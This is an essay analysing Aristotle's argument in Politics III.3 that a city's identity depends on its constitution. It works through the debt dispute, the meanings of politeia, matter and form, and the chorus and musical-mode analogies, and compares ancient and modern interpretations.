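# Aristotle's argument that a city changes identity when its constitution changes

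## What Politics III.3 asks and the terms it uses

In the third chapter of Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle (384–322 BC) asks what makes a city the same city over time. He answers that the constitution does so more than anything else, so a city whose constitution becomes different in kind is no longer the same city. He comes to the question through a dispute about debts. In an invented example of such a dispute, a few rich families govern a Greek city and borrow fifty talents of silver from a foreign lender in the city's name. A year later, the poorer inhabitants drive the families out and set up a democracy. When the lender asks for his money, the new assembly tells him to collect it from the men who borrowed it.

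The lender can point out that the walls, the harbour and most of the people are still there. The democrats can reply that a handful of men who ruled by force had no authority to bind everyone else. Aristotle reports that people did argue in the democrats' way after the fall of an oligarchy (rule by the wealthy few) or a tyranny, and Athens had dealt with a loan of this sort in 403 BC. But the lender's claim that "the city" owes him money assumes that the city that borrowed it and the city that now has a democracy are the same, and neither side has examined that assumption.

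The chapter is about fifty lines long in Greek. Scholars cite it by the page, column and line of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century edition, in which it runs from 1276a6 to 1276b15. It is very compressed because, as Kamtekar and Reid (2024) point out in *Aristotle's Social and Political Philosophy*, later editors compiled the surviving works from things Aristotle wrote for use inside his school. He explains several of the terms he relies on elsewhere in Book III or in other works.

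### The place of the chapter in Book III

Book III is mainly about constitutions, but according to *Aristotle Politics 3.6* (2023), a seminar handout from the British School at Athens, Aristotle first has to deal with two disputed questions, what a city is and what a citizen is, which takes him five chapters. The quarrel about debts already appears in the opening lines of chapter 1, where some people say that the city did a certain act and others say that only the oligarchy or the tyrant did it. Aristotle responds by looking at what a city consists of. A city is a composite, a whole made of arranged parts, and its parts are citizens.

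Aristotle first defines a citizen as someone who shares in judging and in office, and he counts sitting on a jury or voting in the assembly as an office without a fixed term. Living in the city is not enough, since resident aliens and slaves live there too. Nor is the right to sue and be sued, because a treaty can give that right to foreigners. He admits that his definition fits a democracy best. At Sparta, by contrast, magistrates known as ephors heard suits about contracts while the elders tried homicides, and at Carthage magistrates decided every case. He therefore loosens the definition so that a citizen is anyone with the right to take part in deliberative or judicial office.

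So who counts as a citizen varies with the constitution. A man who is a citizen in a democracy will often not be one in an oligarchy. Mulhern (2012), in *Politeia as Citizenship in Aristotle*, cites an example from the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a history that came out of Aristotle's school. The oligarchs who ruled Athens in 404 BC gave a share in citizenship to only 3,000 men. Many others who had voted and judged under the democracy could no longer do either, even though they had not moved away.

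Scholars disagree about how to describe the men left out. Poddighe, in *Aristotle on Citizenship as Sharing (Koinōnein) in the Political Community*, argues that citizenship for Aristotle has no degrees: a person either has access to ruling, through the assembly and courts if not through high office, or is outside the political community. Her opponents think Aristotle allows for lesser grades of citizen, partly because a monarchy would otherwise have only one citizen, the monarch. The dispute matters for chapter 3 because, if Poddighe is right, a narrow oligarchy removes most of the former citizens from the city, understood as a body of citizens, rather than just demoting them, even though they go on living there.

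In chapter 2, Aristotle considers a rival definition, used by cities in practice, on which a citizen is someone whose parents were both citizens. He finds it handy but shallow, since it cannot apply to a city's founders. He repeats a joke by the orator Gorgias, that the magistrates of Larissa make Larissaeans the way mortar-makers make mortars. A harder case arose after the Athenians expelled their tyrants, when the reformer Cleisthenes enrolled many foreigners and slaves in the citizen tribes. Critics doubted whether these people *ought* to be citizens. Aristotle replies that men who hold office unjustly still hold it, and since holding office of some sort makes someone a citizen, the newcomers were citizens.

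Chapter 3 begins from that doubt. Aristotle says that the question whether someone is justly a citizen is connected with the earlier dispute about the acts of a city, but he does not say how. *The Fundamental Political Fact* (Samad 2011) suggests that the common advantage connects them. Newcomers are justly citizens if their joining serves it, and the democrats disown the old government's agreements because that government did not serve it. There may also be a plainer connection, since in both disputes somebody argues that what should not have happened did not really happen. The critics of Cleisthenes say that people enrolled unjustly are not really citizens, and the democrats say that a contract made by an unjust ruler is not really the city's. Aristotle has just rejected this reasoning in the case of citizens.

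Poddighe (2025), in *Sulla definizione di cittadino nel libro III della Politica*, goes further and holds that the purpose of the whole inquiry into the citizen is to identify who bears political responsibility. On that view, Aristotle defines the citizen in order to address the dispute about debts, and he returns to that dispute in chapter 3.

### City, citizen and constitution

"City" translates *polis*. A Greek city governed itself and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* explains, was sovereign over the farmland around it, which is why many translators prefer "city-state" or "state". Aristotle defines it as a body of citizens large enough for a self-sufficient life. The definition doesn't mention walls or territory, and it leaves out most of the people who lived in any actual city, since women, slaves and resident foreigners had no share in office. In chapter 3 he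 speaks sometimes of inhabitants and sometimes of citizens, which are very different groups.

"Constitution" translates *politeia*, which presents greater difficulties. Chapter 1 provisionally describes a constitution as a certain arrangement of a city's inhabitants. Chapter 6 gives a fuller account, defining it as the arrangement of a city's offices, above all the sovereign one. Aristotle therefore claims in chapter 3 that a city's identity depends on its constitution before he has said exactly what a constitution is.

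Rhodes (2018), in *What Is a Constitution?*, explains that the Greek idea of a constitution centred on who the citizens were and what part they had in deliberation, administration and justice. He contrasts this with the modern sense, for which his model is the text that the American convention signed on 17 September 1787. Some Greek cities did write down rules on these matters, but Aristotle does not mean a document, and a reader who assumes he does will misunderstand his argument about identity. Rhodes also notes Aristotle's remark that a city with a formally democratic constitution may run it in an oligarchic way, and the reverse. In another passage Aristotle calls the constitution a city's way of life.

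This is the main complaint of those who translate *politeia* as "regime". Samad adopts the word from Peter Simpson, a translator of the *Politics*, who holds that "constitution" suggests a set of rules, whereas Aristotle means a body of rulers, close to what English speakers call the establishment. "Regime" also keeps the sense of a way of life, as in an athlete's regime. The best evidence for this translation is in chapter 6, where Aristotle defines the constitution as an arrangement of offices, then says almost at once that the ruling body is sovereign everywhere and that the ruling body *is* the constitution. The British School at Athens describes this as a shift from a kind of structure to the people it empowers.

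The word *politeia* first meant "citizenship", and Bearzot, Erdas, Loddo and colleagues, in *Politeia/politeuō*, find that sense already in Herodotus. By 408/7 BC, a treaty between Athens and Selymbria used it for the constitution that the Selymbrians were free to set up as they liked. Aristotle inherited both senses and others. Mulhern (2014), in *ΠΟΛΙΤΕΙΑ in Aristotle's Politica*, sorted all 522 occurrences in the *Politics*, where the text allowed, into citizenship, citizen body, constitution and regime. He finds all four senses among the six occurrences in III.3, where the widely used Penguin translation has "constitution" every time.

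One of those six is in the argument's conclusion, at 1276b11, where Mulhern chooses "citizen body". That would make Aristotle say that a city is the same when its citizen body is the same. This can hardly mean the same individuals, because Aristotle immediately sets aside whether the inhabitants are the same people or entirely different ones. If "citizen body" is right, it has to mean something like the way the city distributes citizenship, which is close to "constitution". The drawback of "regime" is that in ordinary English a country gets a new one whenever one clique ousts another, whereas Aristotle is concerned with a change in kind, such as from oligarchy to democracy. "Constitution" is the safer word here, provided it means the actual arrangement of offices.

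### Matter, form and two kinds of sameness

Aristotle uses the distinction between matter and form, from his general philosophy, to explain why a change of constitution affects the city itself. The matter of a thing is what it is made of, and its form is the organisation that makes this material the thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) gives the example of a drinking cup, whose matter is clay and whose form is the shape the potter gives it, roughly a cylinder closed at one end. The same clay in another shape would have been a lamp or a tile. In a city, the matter is the citizens, together with the territory and its resources, and the form is the constitution.

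The comparison has a weak point, because clay stays clay whatever the potter does with it, but by Aristotle's own definition a person is a citizen only under some constitution. When the form of a city changes, the same people may remain without all still being citizens, so part of the city's matter may change too, as it did at Athens with the 3,000.

"The same" also needs care, because it has two meanings that everyday speech seldom separates. If a guest breaks a cup and replaces it with another of the same pattern, the two cups are the same in kind, meaning that they are of one type, but they are not numerically the same, because they are two individual things. Likewise, two Greek democracies are the same in kind but are still two cities.

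The lender wants to know whether this city is the same individual that borrowed from him, which is a question about numerical sameness. Close resemblance would not be enough, and a city that has gone from oligarchy to democracy may no longer even be of the same type. A criterion of identity over time is a rule that says which changes a thing survives and which end it, and Aristotle seems to be looking for one. The Greek leaves some room for doubt, however, because his word for "form", *eidos*, is also his word for "kind". Modern readers disagree about whether he means that a new constitution produces a new individual city or only a city of a new kind.

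### The moves of the chapter

With these terms in hand, the order of Aristotle's argument is as follows.

1. New democracies refuse to honour contracts on the ground that the tyrant, and not the city, made them; Aristotle answers that some democracies rest on force too (1276a6–16).
2. He turns to the general question of when a city is the same and when it is different, and calls it superficial to look only to place and inhabitants (1276a17–24).
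3. He asks what makes people who live in one place a single city, rules out a shared wall, and postpones the question of size (1276a24–34).
4. He considers whether a city stays the same through the continuing stock of its inhabitants, as a river does while its water flows away (1276a34–b1).
5. He describes the city as a partnership of citizens in a constitution, infers that it seems to be different when the constitution becomes different in kind, and compares other composites, including a chorus (1276b1–9).
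6. He concludes that the sameness of a city lies chiefly in its constitution, and sets aside as a separate matter whether the changed city must meet its commitments (1276b9–15).

The final remark has misled at least one translator. In William Ellis's eighteenth-century translation, Aristotle puts off the question whether it is right to "dissolve the community" when the constitution changes. Benjamin Jowett has him ask whether a city ought to fulfil its engagements. Jowett's reading is surely better, because the Greek verb can mean settling a debt as well as dissolving something, and the chapter began with unpaid obligations.

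Aristotle thus separates the question of whether the city is the same from the question of whether it must pay, which both parties to the quarrel treat as one. The lender argues that the city owes him the money because it is the same city, and the democrats argue that it doesn't because it is a different one. Neither conclusion follows without a further principle. An heir may have to repay his dead father's debt even though he is a different person, and a man may owe nothing on a contract he was forced to sign even though he is the same person who signed it.

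## The first steps: refused contracts, then place, population and descent

In Aristotle's account, the democrats give only one reason for disowning a tyrant's contracts, which is that some constitutions rest on force and do not exist for the common advantage. With the missing steps filled in, their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A government acts for the city only if it rules for the common advantage and not by force.
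2. The tyrant ruled by force and for his own benefit.
3. So when the tyrant borrowed, the city did not borrow.
4. A city owes only what it has itself undertaken.
5. So the city owes nothing on the tyrant's loan.

This argument does not require the city to have become a different one. Step 3 makes most sense if the city existed throughout the tyranny but was never a party to the loan, and so never owed the lender anything, much as a family owes nothing for wine that a burglar orders on their telephone. A democrat could also make a different claim, that the city did owe the money but has since ceased to exist.

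The first step also joins two conditions that a government can meet separately. Peisistratus took Athens by force in the sixth century BC, yet the *Constitution of the Athenians* reports that he governed it moderately. An elected council, meanwhile, can enrich its own members without using force. Aristotle does not say whether his democrats would disown a government that met only one of the conditions.

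Greeks used this kind of argument about more than money. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides gives a speech the Thebans made in 427 BC, when the Spartans were trying the defenders of Plataea, a small town allied with Athens. The Plataeans had reminded their judges that half a century earlier they alone among the Boeotians, the people of the region around Thebes, had refused to join the Persian invaders. The Thebans, who had joined, answered that Thebes then had neither a democracy nor an oligarchy under law. A few men, they said, ruled it in a way close to tyranny. Expecting a Persian victory to make their position safer, these men held the people down by force and let the Persians in. The Thebans argued that the city as a whole was not its own master, and that nobody should blame it for what it did wrong while it lacked its laws.

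The Thebans claim less than Aristotle's democrats do. They speak of wrongs that the city did, so they seem to accept that the city acted and to plead that it had no control over itself. Such an excuse may remove blame without removing a debt. A man who faints and falls through a shop window has done nothing wrong, but he may still have to pay for the glass.

It was also a convenient excuse. Herodotus says that soon after the invasion, the victorious Greeks demanded the surrender of the Theban leaders who had sided with Persia. One of them, Timagenidas, said that Thebes had taken the Persian side as a community and that he and his friends had not acted alone, though he had a personal interest in saying so.

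### What Aristotle's reply proves

Aristotle answers that some democracies are like this too, and that their acts belong to the city just as much as those of an oligarchy or a tyranny. Jowett's translation mentions only democracies founded on violence. In the vaguer Greek, some cities have democracies "in this way", which may also cover democracies that fail to serve the common advantage. If it does, his reply is stronger, because in chapter 7 he classes democracy itself as a deviant constitution that serves the poor and not everyone. On his view, the democrats' test would then imply that almost nothing an ordinary Greek democracy did was an act of the city.

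The reply works against someone who wants to apply the test to only one government. In the example of the fifty talents, the poor drove the ruling families out, presumably by force. If force stops a government from acting for the city, the assembly that voted to turn the lender away was not acting for the city either, and its refusal is no more valid than the loan. Samad notes more generally that anyone can use the standards of consent and the common advantage against any constitution, including democracy. Samad adds that every government claims to serve the common advantage, and that oligarchs who claim this may be sincere, because they have a different idea of what it is.

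Still, Aristotle has proved only that the tyrant's acts and the violent democracy's acts are either both the city's or both not. A democrat could concede that a democracy which rests on force does not act for the city. This position is consistent but hard to accept, since it implies that a city might go for generations without making a treaty, founding a colony or passing a law. Aristotle's verdict on the citizens whom Cleisthenes enrolled suggests instead that such regimes do act for the city. By the same reasoning, a tyrant who borrows in the city's name borrows as its ruler, though Aristotle never draws that conclusion about the loan.

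A more careful democrat could apply the common-advantage test to single acts instead of whole governments. The loan would then be the city's if the tyrant spent the silver on the harbour, but not if he spent it on his bodyguard. Aristotle's reply does not work against this version, which already treats tyrants and violent democracies alike. But this version probably has more to do with the grounds for paying than with who the borrower was.

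Aristotle leaves the test unrefined and says that the dispute leads to the question of when a city is the same and when it is different. Samad explains this turn through the patriot, who wants to be loyal to the city whatever its constitution and so assumes that the city exists apart from any constitution. The burglar story contains the same assumption. There is also a simpler reason to ask this question. The present democracy owes the money as the original borrower only if the tyrant's loan was the city's act when he made it and the city now is that same city. The dispute about force concerns only the first condition.

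### Place, people and walls

The obvious test of whether a city is the same is whether the same people live in the same place. Aristotle calls this test superficial because people and land can separate, and some inhabitants can live in one place and some in another.

Greeks had seen a people leave its city and a people split among several settlements. In 480 BC the Athenians abandoned Athens to the Persians and moved to the island of Salamis, the town of Troezen and their ships. According to Herodotus, a Corinthian mocked the Athenian commander Themistocles for having no city, and Themistocles replied that the Athenians had a city and a country as long as they had two hundred manned ships. In 385 BC the Spartans pulled down the walls of Mantinea and made its people live in scattered villages. About fifteen years later the Mantineans moved back together and rebuilt the town.

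These cases suggest that a city can survive the loss of its place, at least for a while. The Athenians on Salamis also suggest that its people matter. Aristotle calls the difficulty mild, because the word for "city" has more than one sense. *Polis* could mean the built-up town, which the Persians burned, or the political community, which had left by sea.

He then asks what makes people who do live in one place a single city. He says it cannot be the wall, since someone could build a wall round the whole Peloponnese. That peninsula contained Sparta, Corinth, Argos and dozens of smaller self-governing cities, and a wall would not have merged them into one. Babylon did have a wall, but Aristotle thinks it was the size of a nation rather than a city. People said that three days after an enemy took it, some inhabitants had still not noticed.

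The wall and Babylon concern what makes many people one city at a given time, whereas the lender wants to know whether a city is the same at two different times. The questions are connected because it is hard to say whether something has lasted without knowing what counts as one such thing. Babylon also hints at what Aristotle thinks unifies a city. In Book VII of the *Politics* he says that an oversized population can hardly have a constitution. No herald could make himself heard by so many people, and citizens who do not know one another's characters will choose officials and decide lawsuits badly. If that is what was wrong with Babylon, its real defect was that its people could not govern themselves together, and the length of its wall was only a sign of this.

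### The river, and whether the criteria work in combination

Descent is a more plausible basis for a city's identity than a wall. Aristotle asks whether a city stays the same through descent while its citizens die and others are born, just as people call a river or a spring the same although its water is always flowing away and being replaced. He accepts this ordinary way of speaking, unlike Heraclitus, a philosopher who lived at Ephesus around 500 BC and said that nobody can step into the same river twice. Aristotle seems content to call the population the same in this sense, but he doubts that this makes the city the same and suggests that the city may change while the generations continue.

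Aristotle considers place, people and descent together as well as one at a time. In the river question he supposes that the same stock of people goes on living in the same place, and he still thinks that the city may have changed. It is therefore slightly unfair to criticize this chapter for overlooking the possibility that the three are sufficient together even if none is sufficient alone.

Aristotle does not, however, refute the combination of people and place. He rejects the wall as a criterion with a counterexample any Greek would have accepted, since a wall could be built around the Peloponnese and nobody thought the Peloponnese was one city. He gives no such counterexample for a settled people in its own land. He proposes instead that the people are the same and the city is not, and supports this by saying that a city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution. But one might have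 expected the elimination of the other criteria to support that thesis.

Samad says that at this stage Aristotle establishes the primacy of the regime mostly by showing that population and location don't determine a city's identity. That seems to credit the negative part of the argument with too much. Aristotle can reject a wall as the basis of a city's identity without assuming anything about constitutions, but his rejection of a continuing people in a continuing place works only for someone who already believes that the constitution, as the city's form, matters more than either.

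In chapter 9 of the same book, Aristotle comes closer to arguing against the combination. He imagines Megara and Corinth so close together that their walls touch, and says they would not be one city even if their citizens intermarried. He then considers people who trade with and defend one another. He concludes that a city needs such things, but that even all of them together are not enough to make one.

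This is a good argument about how two cities might become one. It does less to show that a city becomes a different one when its constitution changes, because what it takes to start something may differ from what it takes to keep it going. A marriage, for example, needs a ceremony to begin but not to continue.

Aristotle's elimination of rival criteria leaves one out. Sedley (1982), in *The Stoic Criterion of Identity*, discusses people and other living things, not cities. He remarks that the Stoics might have done well to count a thing as the same for as long as it remains continuous in space and time and still belongs to its species. Adapted to cities, this criterion would mean that Athens lasts as long as an unbroken succession of Athenians continues to form a city, under any constitution. The examples of the Peloponnesian wall, Babylon and the river are no evidence against it. To reject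 it, Aristotle would need a further argument that the relevant kind is "democracy" or "oligarchy" and not simply "city".

### The debtor, the court and the living city

Other ancient writers were less concerned with constitutions than with whether anything can stay the same while it gains and loses parts. The oldest of these discussions is a joke about a debt in a comedy by Epicharmus, who wrote at Syracuse. Sedley dates the scene to the first decades of the fifth century BC and reconstructs it from one twelve-line quotation and two later references.

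A man who owes his share of the cost of a coming banquet has no money. He asks his creditor whether adding or removing a pebble leaves the same number of pebbles, and whether a cubit with a piece cut off is still a cubit. The creditor says no to both. The debtor replies that people are always growing or shrinking, so neither of them is the man he was yesterday, and the debtor is not the man who ran up the debt. The creditor hits him and, when he protests, says that somebody else struck the blow.

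Later philosophers called this the Growing Argument. The sceptics who later ran Plato's Academy used it against the Stoics. On Sedley's account, Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in the late third century BC, replied that different things can be true of one object under different descriptions. A man described as a lump of matter stops existing when he eats, because his matter changes, but described as this particular human being he lasts from birth to death, and it is surely the human being who owes for the banquet. Sedley observes that nobody in the fourth century BC had properly analysed the puzzle, although Aristotle's metaphysical writings contain ideas that could be used to answer it. The river passage supplies a little of the answer, since Aristotle assumes there that a thing can outlast all the material it is made of.

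The debtor says that he is someone else because his matter has changed, whereas the democrats' city has kept most of its matter and changed its form. But the creditor's response to the debtor works against the democrats too. If the democracy is not the city that borrowed under the oligarchy, it is not the city that lent under the oligarchy either, and it would have trouble justifying its right to collect on loans the oligarchy made or to keep the oligarchy's ships.

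The Roman lawyer Publius Alfenus Varus, consul in 39 BC, faced a more practical version of the puzzle when he had to say whether replacing some of the judges partway through a case made it a different court. In an opinion that survives in the *Digest*, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533, he answered that the court would be the same even if every judge had changed. He argued that people regard a legion as the same though many of its soldiers have died and been replaced. They also regard the Roman people as the same as a century before, though nobody from that time is alive, and a ship as the same after repairs have replaced every plank. If changing the parts made something a different thing, he reasoned, none of us would be who we were a year ago, since tiny particles leave our bodies every day and others replace them.

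Alfenus borrowed some of this from the Greeks. A lecture summary from the Collège de France traces his reasoning to a philosophical classification of bodies into three kinds: unitary things, such as a stone; things with parts that hold together, such as a ship; and things whose parts are separate but which we think of as one body, such as a people.

He disagrees with Aristotle less than he seems to. He concludes that a thing remains the same while its *species* remains the same. The Latin word can mean "form", so he and Aristotle may agree that form matters more than material. Mussawir (2022) gives a reason to doubt this comparison in *The Term Species in Justinian's Digest*, arguing that the word in the *Digest* refers to something the jurists worked out case by case, and that their meaning competes with the Greek theory of forms.

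Even if the comparison holds, Alfenus supports only half of what Aristotle needs. He says that a thing survives while its form survives, but it doesn't follow that the thing perishes when its form changes. Alfenus was consul while the triumvirs, three men with emergency powers, were governing Rome, though he may have written the opinion at some other time. It doesn't mention changes of constitution or suggest that a new form of government could produce a new Roman people.

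Aristotle's real opponent is Plutarch, who wrote *De Sera Numinis Vindicta*, an essay on why the gods are so slow to punish, around AD 100. Plutarch has to explain how a city can justly suffer for what its inhabitants did generations earlier. He says that a city is one continuous thing, like a living creature. It does not become something else as it ages, and it still deserves praise or punishment for what it has done collectively, as long as the community that binds it together keeps its unity.

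Plutarch says that dividing a city into many cities by date is like dividing one man into several because he used to be a boy. He compares this to Epicharmus's debtor, and to a guest who was invited yesterday but is uninvited today because he is now someone else. He thinks people change more than cities do. A traveller who returns to Athens after thirty years will find much the same manners, amusements and quarrels, but may hardly recognise an old friend. Plutarch adds that since a city shares in the glory of its earlier inhabitants, it should also take their blame. This argument would count against a democracy that repudiated a tyrant's loans but kept using the temples he had built.

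Plutarch tests his claim on changes in customs over thirty years, but he doesn't discuss a revolution, the case that matters most for Aristotle. He also stretches the claim to families, arguing that a family is one continuous thing too because children carry part of their parents in them. He half-jokes that the Syracusans would have done less wrong by punishing the descendants of the tyrant Dionysius than by throwing his corpse out of their territory. Few people now would accept that a child deserves punishment for a father's crimes. But one can reject Plutarch's claim about families and still accept his claim about communities, which is the only one needed for cities.

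That claim is closer to Aristotle's view than it first seems. Plutarch says a community, or *koinōnia*, holds a city together, and Aristotle uses the same word for the partnership of citizens, so both can say that a city lasts as long as its partnership does. For Plutarch, a revolution would end the city only if it broke the community apart. Aristotle specifies that the partnership is *in a constitution*, and his case against a city like Plutarch's depends on that addition.

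## The argument from form: the chorus and the musical modes

The words "in a constitution" come in a long sentence that contains nearly all of Aristotle's positive case (1276b1–9). With the unstated steps filled in, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. A city is a partnership.
2. More exactly, it is a partnership of citizens in a constitution.
3. So the constitution is the form of the partnership, the way its members are put together.
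4. Any partnership or other composite is different when the form of its composition is different in kind.
5. When a constitution of one kind replaces another, as democracy replaces oligarchy, the form of the partnership is different in kind.
6. So the city is no longer the same.
7. So anyone judging whether a city is the same must look above all to its constitution.

Steps 3 and 5 are largely a reader's additions, and other versions are possible. David Keyt, known for breaking Aristotle's political arguments into numbered steps, admits that the text always leaves room for rival reconstructions. A reviewer of his collected papers in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (*Nature and Justice*, 2017) adds that it is hard to capture anything in the text that isn't an argument in a list of premises. The list here omits Aristotle's hedges, since he writes that the city "would seem" not to be the same and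 draws the last step only "if this is so".

### What supports the premises

The first step is uncontroversial, since Aristotle opens Book I by observing that every city is a partnership aiming at some good. He has also spent two chapters of Book III arguing that the partners are the citizens. But he gives no argument here that they are partners in a constitution, which is the claim Plutarch would have resisted.

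Aristotle offers a little support in the next chapter, where he compares citizens to sailors. One rows, another steers and a third keeps lookout, but all work for a safe voyage. Citizens too have different jobs and a common task, the safety of their partnership. He says this partnership is the constitution. The comparison repeats the second step more than it defends it, and it could also support the opposing view. If sailors who have always obeyed an appointed captain start to elect one, most people would say the same crew now runs itself differently.

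Aristotle could have made a better argument. If partnerships exist for some good, we can tell them apart by the good they pursue. A choir and a savings club are two partnerships even if they have the same members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the constitution defines the city's aim, and Aristotle complains that oligarchs treat the city as a business for increasing wealth while democrats treat it as an association for liberty and equality. In that case, a revolution changes what the citizens are partners in. This is probably the best defence of the second step, though it fails if a city's purpose stays the same through revolutions, as some scholars think.

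The fourth step is a general principle, and Aristotle only illustrates it. He introduces both the chorus and the musical modes with "we say", so his evidence is how Greeks talked. He comes closer to arguing for it in the *Metaphysics*, where he says that the syllable "ba" cannot just be the letters *b* and *a*, because the letters can still exist when the syllable no longer does. The syllable must involve something more, and the obvious candidate is the arrangement of the letters. This is a good reason to think that the same parts need not make the same whole.

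The fourth step makes the stronger claim that no whole stays the same when its form changes in kind. But an army stays the same when its soldiers spread out from a column into a line. Aristotle would no doubt reply that the army's form is something like its chain of command, not the column. That is a fair reply, but it means nobody can apply the principle without first deciding which of a thing's arrangements is its form. Aristotle has already decided this for the city in the third step.

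### The same singers in a tragedy and a comedy

At Athens, choruses sang and danced in both tragedies and comedies. Aristotle says that we call a tragic chorus different from a comic one, although the members are often the same people. In each chorus they are organised to give a different kind of performance, with its own songs, dances and part in the play. The example shows that two different choruses can have the same members, so a lender who says that the city must be the same because the same people live in it needs a further reason.

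However, Athenians assembled each chorus for a particular production. A playwright applied to a magistrate, who "granted a chorus", a rich man paid for its training, and the singers went home after the festival. If the same men sang in a tragedy one spring and a comedy the next, somebody had recruited and trained them twice. That alone could explain why people counted two choruses, and they would presumably have counted two even if both plays had been tragedies. The example therefore doesn't show that the difference in form makes them two choruses.

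A fairer test would use a chorus with a continuous history as well as the same members. An opera chorus that sings *Carmen* on Friday and *The Marriage of Figaro* on Saturday is one chorus that has performed twice, even though one opera is tragic and the other comic. A city seems more like this chorus than like the Athenian kind, because its people do not disband when an oligarchy falls and have to be recruited again for a democracy.

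Aristotle could answer that the Greek word for a chorus meant the group that gave a certain performance, and that the opera singers form a chorus only in a looser sense. He may be right about the Greek, but the example of the chorus can't show whether "city" works like the stricter word or the looser one.

### The same notes in two modes

Aristotle's second example is the musical modes, the patterns of intervals that Greek musicians used. He says that we call a scale different when it is Dorian at one time and Phrygian at another, though its notes are the same. Historians are unsure exactly how the modes of his day worked, but the modes described by later Greek theorists can be illustrated on the white keys of a piano. The Greek Dorian runs from E up to the next E and begins with a half step, while the Phrygian runs from D to D and begins with a whole step. Both use the same seven notes,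 but the whole and half steps come in a different order.

Aristotle thought the order mattered a great deal. In Book VIII of the *Politics* he says that the Dorian mode leaves listeners composed and the Phrygian excites them. In Book IV he reports that some people counted only these two modes as basic and treated the rest as varieties of them, just as they counted only two constitutions as basic, oligarchy and democracy. He preferred a different classification of constitutions, but his students would have found the comparison with music familiar.

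William Ellis's translation of Aristotle has "the same hands" produce the two harmonies, which turns this into another example about performers. The Greek word means notes, so Jowett's "sounds" is closer. Read this way, the modes are in one respect a better example than the chorus, whose members can join or leave. When the same notes make two scales, only their arrangement can account for the difference.

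The modes are a worse model of change, though, because a Dorian scale never turns into a Phrygian one. A musician stops playing in one mode and starts playing in the other on the same lyre. The lender could say that Athens is the lyre and that oligarchy and democracy are two ways of tuning it. A scale is also more like a type than an individual thing, since musicians in Athens and Thebes can play the Dorian scale at the same moment. This is one reason modern readers disagree about whether Aristotle means that a revolution produces a new individual city.

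### How citizens can be the matter of a city

Notes do not depend on the mode to be notes, and singers do not depend on what they sing to be men, but people are citizens only because a constitution makes them so. The city's matter (its citizens) therefore seems to depend on its form (its constitution).

In Book VII, chapter 4, Aristotle asks what a lawgiver needs to set up the best city. A weaver or a shipbuilder needs suitable material, and the better prepared the material is, the better the product will be. The lawgiver likewise needs people, in the right number and of the right character, and a suitable territory. Leunissen translates the first mention of these materials as "a quantity of citizens and land" in *Biology and Teleology in Aristotle’s Account of the City*. A few lines later, however, the Greek has "human beings" instead of "citizens".

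The change of word suggests a solution. The matter of a city is people, who exist before the constitution, and some of them are called "citizens" once the constitution has organised them. Likewise, people exist before the chorus and are called "chorus members" once they are organised into one. Aristotle even calls the lawgiver's resources *chorēgia*, a word that originally meant paying for a chorus.

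Leunissen adds that the lawgiver's material is a natural community of people who already live in households and villages, rather than a crowd of unconnected individuals. This material limits what he can do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a builder shouldn't try to make a house out of sand, and Aristotle objects on similar grounds to Plato's proposal that citizens should hold children and property in common, because people look after what is their own.

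Panayides (2024), in *On the Priority of the Aristotelian Polis over the Individual*, compares a city's people to bricks. He distinguishes two ways in which matter can take on a form. When an animal develops, the material it came from does not survive, and the animal's parts cannot exist without the whole. A hand cut off a living body is a hand only in name, because it can no longer do what hands do. Bricks, however, are still bricks after a builder has made them into a house, and they remain so if he takes one out or knocks the house down.

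Aristotle compares a person cut off from the city to a severed hand, which might suggest that an exile stops being human. Panayides tests this on Philoctetes, a hero of Greek legend stranded alone on an island. Philoctetes can't live a full human life there, but he keeps the capacity for one and could resume it if rescued. He therefore remains human, as a brick removed from a wall remains a brick.

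If this is right, Aristotle can consistently speak of the same people before and after a revolution. But a revolution also changes which of them belong to the city. In chapter 5 he says that a hired labourer can be a citizen under some constitutions but never in an oligarchy, where office requires property. Labourers who were citizens of a democracy therefore lose their citizenship when an oligarchy replaces it. A craftsman can be a citizen in an oligarchy, because many craftsmen are rich, although Thebes had a law that barred a man from office until he had been out of trade for ten years.

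Aristotle doesn't mention that a comic chorus would lose members if it switched to tragedy. A comic chorus had twenty-four members and a tragic chorus of his time had fifteen, so nine men would have had to leave. A revolution usually changes some of the city's matter too, which makes it easier to believe that the city is different afterwards. But this also weakens the argument from form, because the examples are supposed to show what happens when the form changes and the matter stays the same.

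### Whether cities grow or people make them

Scholars have argued for decades about whether Aristotle thinks a city is natural, like an animal, or a product of the lawgiver's art, like a house. The answer affects how long a city can last, because things that grow and things people make seem to survive different changes. An oak is the same plant as the sapling it once was, but a coat cut from an old sail is not the sail.

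In Book I Aristotle says that the city exists by nature. The relationships between man and woman and between master and slave make households, households combine into villages, and several villages make a city, which comes into being for the sake of life and exists for the sake of living well. Yet in the same chapter he credits whoever first set up a city with one of the greatest benefits, and elsewhere he compares the lawgiver to a craftsman.

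In 1987 Keyt argued that these claims conflict. Depew (1989), in *Does Aristotle's Political Philosophy Rest on a Contradiction?*, summarises the charge: Aristotle holds that the city is a natural entity, that it comes into being when a legislator imposes a constitution on social matter, and that nothing can come into being both naturally and by rational art. Keyt called the claim that the city is natural "a blunder at the very root of Aristotle's political philosophy". Lockwood (2022), in *The state of research on Aristotle's Politics*, thinks that both critics and defenders may be expecting too much of Book I, because its main purpose is to show that ruling a city differs from ruling slaves, and Aristotle never sets out to prove the city's naturalness as an independent thesis.

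Some replies to Keyt suggest that a city survives changes of constitution. Depew says that Keyt treats the founding of a city as a single act, when people's deliberate decisions shape the city for as long as it exists. On his view, the city's purpose is always the good life, and different constitutions are different ideas of what that is. If so, this weakens the argument from purpose for Aristotle's second step, because oligarchs and democrats pursue the same good but disagree about what it is. Cherry and Goerner (2006), in *Does Aristotle's Polis Exist 'By Nature'?*, argue that a city develops through action, which Aristotle distinguishes from making, and that the first founder may not have realised what he was starting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Naturalism*, Adriel Trott similarly treats legislation as a movement within the city instead of the work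 of an outsider. These replies don't rule out that a revolution ends a city, but they make it easier to see a revolution as an event in the history of a single city.

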